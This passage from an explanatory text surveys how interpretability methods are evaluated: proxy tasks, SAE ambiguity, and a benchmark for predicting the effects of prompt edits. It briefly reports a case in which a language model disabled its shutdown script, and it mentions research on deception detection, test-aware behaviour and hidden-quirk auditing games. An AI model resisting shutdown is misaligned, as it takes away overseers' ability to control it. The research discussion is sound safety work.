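The search starts by training a varied collection of models and discarding those below the accuracy threshold. Readers then work with one of the remaining models. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses their response times to predict how long people would take with each untested model, based on its similarity to the tested ones. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Readers next test the model with the lowest predicted time minus uncertainty. For example, they would test a model with a predicted time of 23 seconds and an uncertainty of 7 before one with a predicted time of 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 2, because the more uncertain model has a better chance of being very fast.

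Testing fewer models can save a lot of time, but each one tested still needs a user study. If 20 people spend ten minutes on each model, testing 500 models takes about 1,670 hours of their time, and testing ten takes about 33 hours. A computer can count the leaves of all 500 almost instantly.

Lage and colleagues first tried the method in simulations, with a computable proxy in place of human response times. The four proxies were average path length, average number of distinct features on a path, number of nodes, and number of features in the whole model. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked far down the list by another. Measuring the right proxy on only as many inputs as people could realistically handle led to better choices of model than measuring the wrong one accurately. This held on all four data sets, though the neural networks trained on the forest-type data needed more inputs.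 The simulations probably overstate how well the method works, because path length can be computed exactly, while response times vary between people.

The experiments with people used machine learning researchers as participants and showed "trends towards different proxy notions of interpretability on different datasets". These trends give an analyst a reason to repeat the first experiment for a new task instead of reusing a proxy that worked on another, but they are too weak as evidence to show which proxy suits which kind of data.

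Response time is still a proxy, and this score does not include whether the reader's answer was right, so a model that leads people to make quick mistakes could score well. Readers see a neural network only through a small local tree for each input. If the network gives the same output for everything near an input, there is no local tree to read, and the input gets the best possible score. A network could therefore improve its score by having fewer inputs near its decision boundary, without becoming easier to understand. Lage and colleagues note that researchers can replace response time with another measure, such as success at detecting errors, which for the bank would be the officers' score.

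### Judging methods by tasks with checkable results

Methods that look inside language models often can't be checked against a person or panel who knows the right answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging such methods by proxy tasks, which have a checkable result and stand in for a goal researchers can't test yet, such as detecting deception in future models. (Buçinca and colleagues used the same term for the task of predicting an AI's output.) Success on a good proxy task would make researchers believe they had made progress towards the real goal.

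The proposal grew out of disappointing work on SAEs, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind studied for much of 2024. The team measured progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They found designs with smaller errors but couldn't tell what the improvement was good for. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on new kinds of data, and found it was mostly false. They then made SAEs a lower priority, though they still consider them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

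They also insist on trying simple methods first, since a complicated tool is worth using only if it beats them. In one of their cases, a language model told it would be shut down sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause, and changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so they didn't need to study its internal activations.

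Nanda and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law also applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss a careful liar. Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly asking how a method could do well on the task without achieving the goal, and testing on different data.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that this leaves out the hardest part, which is ruling out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Unless the task rules these out, a researcher who succeeds on it can't expect success elsewhere. For instance, a tree that splits on income may help officers even if the black box uses years of employment, as long as the two stay correlated. If many well-paid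 people change jobs next year, the tree will stop working.

The same ambiguity affects SAEs. Write $r$ for an autoencoder's encoder and $q$ for its decoder, so that the reconstruction of an activation $x$ is $q(r(x))$. For any invertible function $a$,

$$q\big(a(a^{-1}(r(x)))\big)=q(r(x)).$$

An autoencoder with encoder $a^{-1}\circ r$ and decoder $q\circ a$ has the same reconstruction error as one with encoder $r$ and decoder $q$, because $a$ and $a^{-1}$ cancel. This holds even if $a$ mixes two concepts together. The sparsity penalty excludes many of these alternatives, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. To separate two concepts, such as a text's sentiment and its topic, researchers need further assumptions or data in which one concept changes without the other.

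In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half were judged to have wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. These judgements were based partly on verbs like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong.

Both groups cite the poor performance of SAE classifiers on new data to support their views. Nanda and colleagues see it as a problem that showed up on a task but not in measures of sparsity and reconstruction. Joshi and colleagues think the failure was to be expected, because the training data hadn't determined which features would generalise. But they also say that predicting such failures remains future work, so for now researchers have little choice but to test on tasks. Their argument is most useful for designing those tests. The bank's analyst, for example, can make up applicants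 with high incomes and new jobs and see what the black box does with them. The officers' score is enough if the bank only wants them to catch more errors on applications like last year's, but it needs this extra evidence if it also tells customers that income was the reason for a refusal.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The Google DeepMind team suggests several proxy tasks, including predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They reasoned that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

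Their pipeline collects 30 responses from a language model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model looks for surprising behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the second model renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, so the original names had probably misled Gemma.

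Each test item is a claim that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The test leaves out claims where the change fell in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigating model selected for testing.

A language model acting as the predictor then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool is an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or an SAE, which lists the active features with their labels. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a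 higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the predictor has | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors. Without the top row, a researcher might have seen 0.81 and called the tools a success. The tools still influenced the predictors. Opus changed its answer on 8% to 16% of claims, usually towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true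 claims.

Similar tools have helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and others try to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a trained-in quirk shows up in the activations but not in the prompt. In ordinary conversations the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters. The same kinds of tool therefore perform differently on two sensible proxy tasks. This difference, which became visible only with a second task, supports Joshi and colleagues' warning about relying on one task.

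Karvonen and colleagues discuss most of the test's limits. Predicting the result of an edit has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can query the model could run the edit. It stands in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. The items favour behaviours with a clean, concrete cause, although the tools did no better on the unfiltered claims. The predictors couldn't experiment on the model, since that would reveal the answer, and nobody knows how high a score is possible without experimenting. The explanations are claims about behaviour, so a high score wouldn't show how the model computes its output.

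The same paper gives a good example of retesting after optimisation. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, then tested them on a task that wasn't in the training. In this task, the user offered an opinion, the model judged whether someone had behaved badly, and it was then asked whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards it said yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% where it hadn't. Training models to write explanations worked less well. A much larger model got better at naming a hint as the cause of its answer, but Qwen3-8B did not.

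### Can language models replace the readers?

Using language models as readers would make all these experiments much cheaper. An investigation in Karvonen and colleagues' test set cost about $1.90, less than the cost of a few minutes of a loan officer's time. A language model is the right reader to test when the intended user is an automated auditor, as it could be for the tools in that test, but it is only another proxy for the reader when the user is a person.

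Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, doubt that such substitutes will give meaningful results, because each setting in which people use explanations is too rich and particular. They argue this rather than test it, but newer evidence gives some support to their caution. In the table above, the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini's score by 0.139 and left the other two almost unchanged, so a researcher would have called the tool harmful if Gemini were the only reader and useless if Opus were. Explanations from the models trained to write them helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

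Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare any of these language models with people, but the models disagree so much about the same explanations that they can't all be good substitutes for the same person. They are probably least reliable for judging size, since a language model can process a tree with 32 leaves without tiring or losing its place.

The bank's analyst can check this as she would for any other proxy, by giving the language model the same trees and applications that the officers saw in the first experiment. Suppose the model scores 66, 72, 75 and 77 on trees with 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves, where the officers scored 65, 70, 71 and 65. The model would then be useful for rejecting trees that are too crude, but it would not show the size at which officers get lost. She could use it to discard most of a search's candidates, keep the 16-leaf limit that came from the officers, and still test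 the final tree on people.
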